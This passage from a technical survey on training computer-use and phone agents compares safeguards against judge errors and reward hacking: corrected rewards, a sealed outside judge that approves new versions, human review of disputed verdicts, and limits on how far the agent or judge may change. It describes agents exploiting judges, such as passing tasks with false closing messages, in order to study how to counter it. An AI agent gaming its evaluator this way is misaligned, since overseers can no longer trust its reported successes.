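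reported gain − gain elsewhere = (reported gain − true gain on the loop's data) + (true gain on the loop's data − gain elsewhere)

Retraining the judge can shrink the first bracket but cannot affect the second, which measures how far a real improvement fails to carry over to new conditions. In runs that started from a stronger planner, a judge that made no errors on the loop's own data would still have approved 8 of 15 new planners, although they did worse in Boston. A phone agent could likewise improve at its practice apps while getting worse at others, and a perfect judge of the practice tasks would not detect the decline.

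*VeriFine* (2026), a system for training models to reason about physical scenes, uses a separate judge based on high-quality human annotations to decide when its working judge needs improvement. The separate judge measures progress on a fixed set of tasks. When the working judge's rewards keep rising but this progress stalls, the system collects cases where the verdicts are uncertain, inconsistent or especially influential, and uses them to improve the working judge. It keeps failures as well as successes, because a judge given only successes cannot learn to tell the two apart.

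### Correcting rewards for known errors

Another option is to leave the judge alone and adjust its rewards. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, estimated their judge's error rates on labelled attempts and corrected the rewards accordingly. If the judge passes a share r of successes and f of failures, the usual correction is

corrected reward = (verdict − f) / (r − f)

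where the verdict is 1 or 0. On average, a real success then earns 1 and a failure earns 0. With r = 0.8 and f = 0.2, a pass is worth 1.33 and a rejection −0.33.

| Training | macOSWorld | WindowsAgentArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, raw rewards | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| One agent, corrected rewards | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| Separate agents, raw rewards | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Separate agents, corrected rewards | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

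The correction improves results in all six comparisons, though several gains are small, but it cannot stop reward hacking. If the error rates are the same for every attempt, a wrongly passed attempt receives the same reward as a correctly passed one. The correction then changes the size of the rewards but not their ranking, and GRPO would cancel the change completely when standardising rewards within each group. Sumyk and Kosovan also warn that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches new screens.

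### An outside judge that decides what to keep

Huang and colleagues' remedy separates training from approval. The loop trains with its usual judge, but a sealed judge, whose data and schedule the loop cannot access, determines whether to keep each new version. It runs the old and new versions in pairs under the same conditions. After each pair, it updates a confidence interval for the average difference in true score. The interval stays valid no matter how often it is checked. The sealed judge keeps the new version if the whole interval is above zero, and returns to the old one if the whole interval is below zero or the testing budget runs out first.

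Each round has at most a 5% chance of approving a worse version, so 20 rounds should produce no more than one such mistake on average. This holds only if the test conditions are independent of training, so each round uses new ones.

On driving comparisons with a known result, the sealed test accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 losses. In a loop designed to make real progress, the planner's score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 with the sealed test deciding what to accept, and to 0.649 with the loop's critic deciding. Many of the critic's mistakes in this loop were missed improvements. It accepted only one of 11 first-round gains, while the sealed test accepted all of them.

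The benefit of the sealed judge was less clear for a simulated robot arm that moved objects. The loop's own judge accepted 65 of 196 failures in one round, yet success rose by 21 points with that judge and by 18 with the sealed one. From new starting positions, success rose by 2 points with the loop's judge and by 6 with the sealed one. A poor judge does not always prevent the agent from improving, particularly when new conditions are similar to old ones.

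Wahi's loops support the same principle in office work. Over about 50 rounds, fixed rules and repeated tests stopped 13 changes. Six of these had already passed the rules and been approved by a language model that reviewed each proposal, but the tests showed that they lowered performance, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer could not tell from the text of a change how it would affect performance.

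A sealed test for a phone agent would need tasks in apps that weren't used in training, and programs or people to judge the results. Testing the old and new versions on real phones would take time, but a bad version that is kept after one round also collects the training data for the next.

### Human rulings on disputes

vivo sends an attempt to a person when its judges disagree. Wan and colleagues' work on a benchmark shows that this is an efficient way to find errors. After one person had labelled more than 300 attempts twice, a Codex judge flagged 51 labels as suspicious. Two people reviewed those cases, corrected 12 and discarded 7 that they could not settle. More than a third of the disputes therefore revealed a problem, for a fraction of the effort of labelling everything again.

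Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. An independent expert who judged the finished set from the instructions, actions and screenshots agreed with only 80.9% of the final labels. The researchers deliberately kept difficult cases, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary attempts. A person's ruling is most valuable when they can see more than the judges did, for example by opening the saved file.

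People could use the same procedure to review a random sample of unanimous verdicts, where errors that the judges share would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Limiting how far a round can move the agent

Limiting how much the agent changes each round, as WebRL does with a KL penalty, can slow both reward hacking and forgetting, but it does not remove an exploit the agent already uses. The optimal policy under such a penalty multiplies the old probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its reward, so two responses with the same reward keep the same relative probability. For example, if a tenth of the agent's passing attempts at a task rely on a false closing message, a tenth still will under the optimal policy, even though the agent passes more often.

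Actual training only approximates this solution, and in the multiplication experiment the outcome depended heavily on step size. When only one problem accepted each wrong answer, the three smallest step sizes reduced the share of wrong answers in all ten runs, while the two largest increased it in all ten and accuracy collapsed. With small steps, training on the problems that rejected a wrong answer had time to suppress it.

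*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a similar limit for the judge. Every update to the judge includes data from a fixed reference. Before adopting the new judge, the system compares the two on pairs of attempts. With q as a judge's score for an attempt and σ as the logistic function, the difference for attempts i and j is

Xᵢⱼ = | σ(qᵢ − qⱼ)_new − σ(qᵢ − qⱼ)_reference |

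The system measures how far a new judge drifts from a reference. If the reference gives an attempt an 80% chance of being the better of two and the new judge gives it 60%, the difference is 0.2. When a statistical test shows that the average difference exceeds a set limit, the system keeps the previous judge. The agent also changes more slowly than the judge, so that the judge can settle before the agent starts to exploit it. This design limits drift from the reference, but it also preserves the reference's mistakes. If the reference accepts confident closing messages on every task, the limit could block the update that teaches the judge to reject them.
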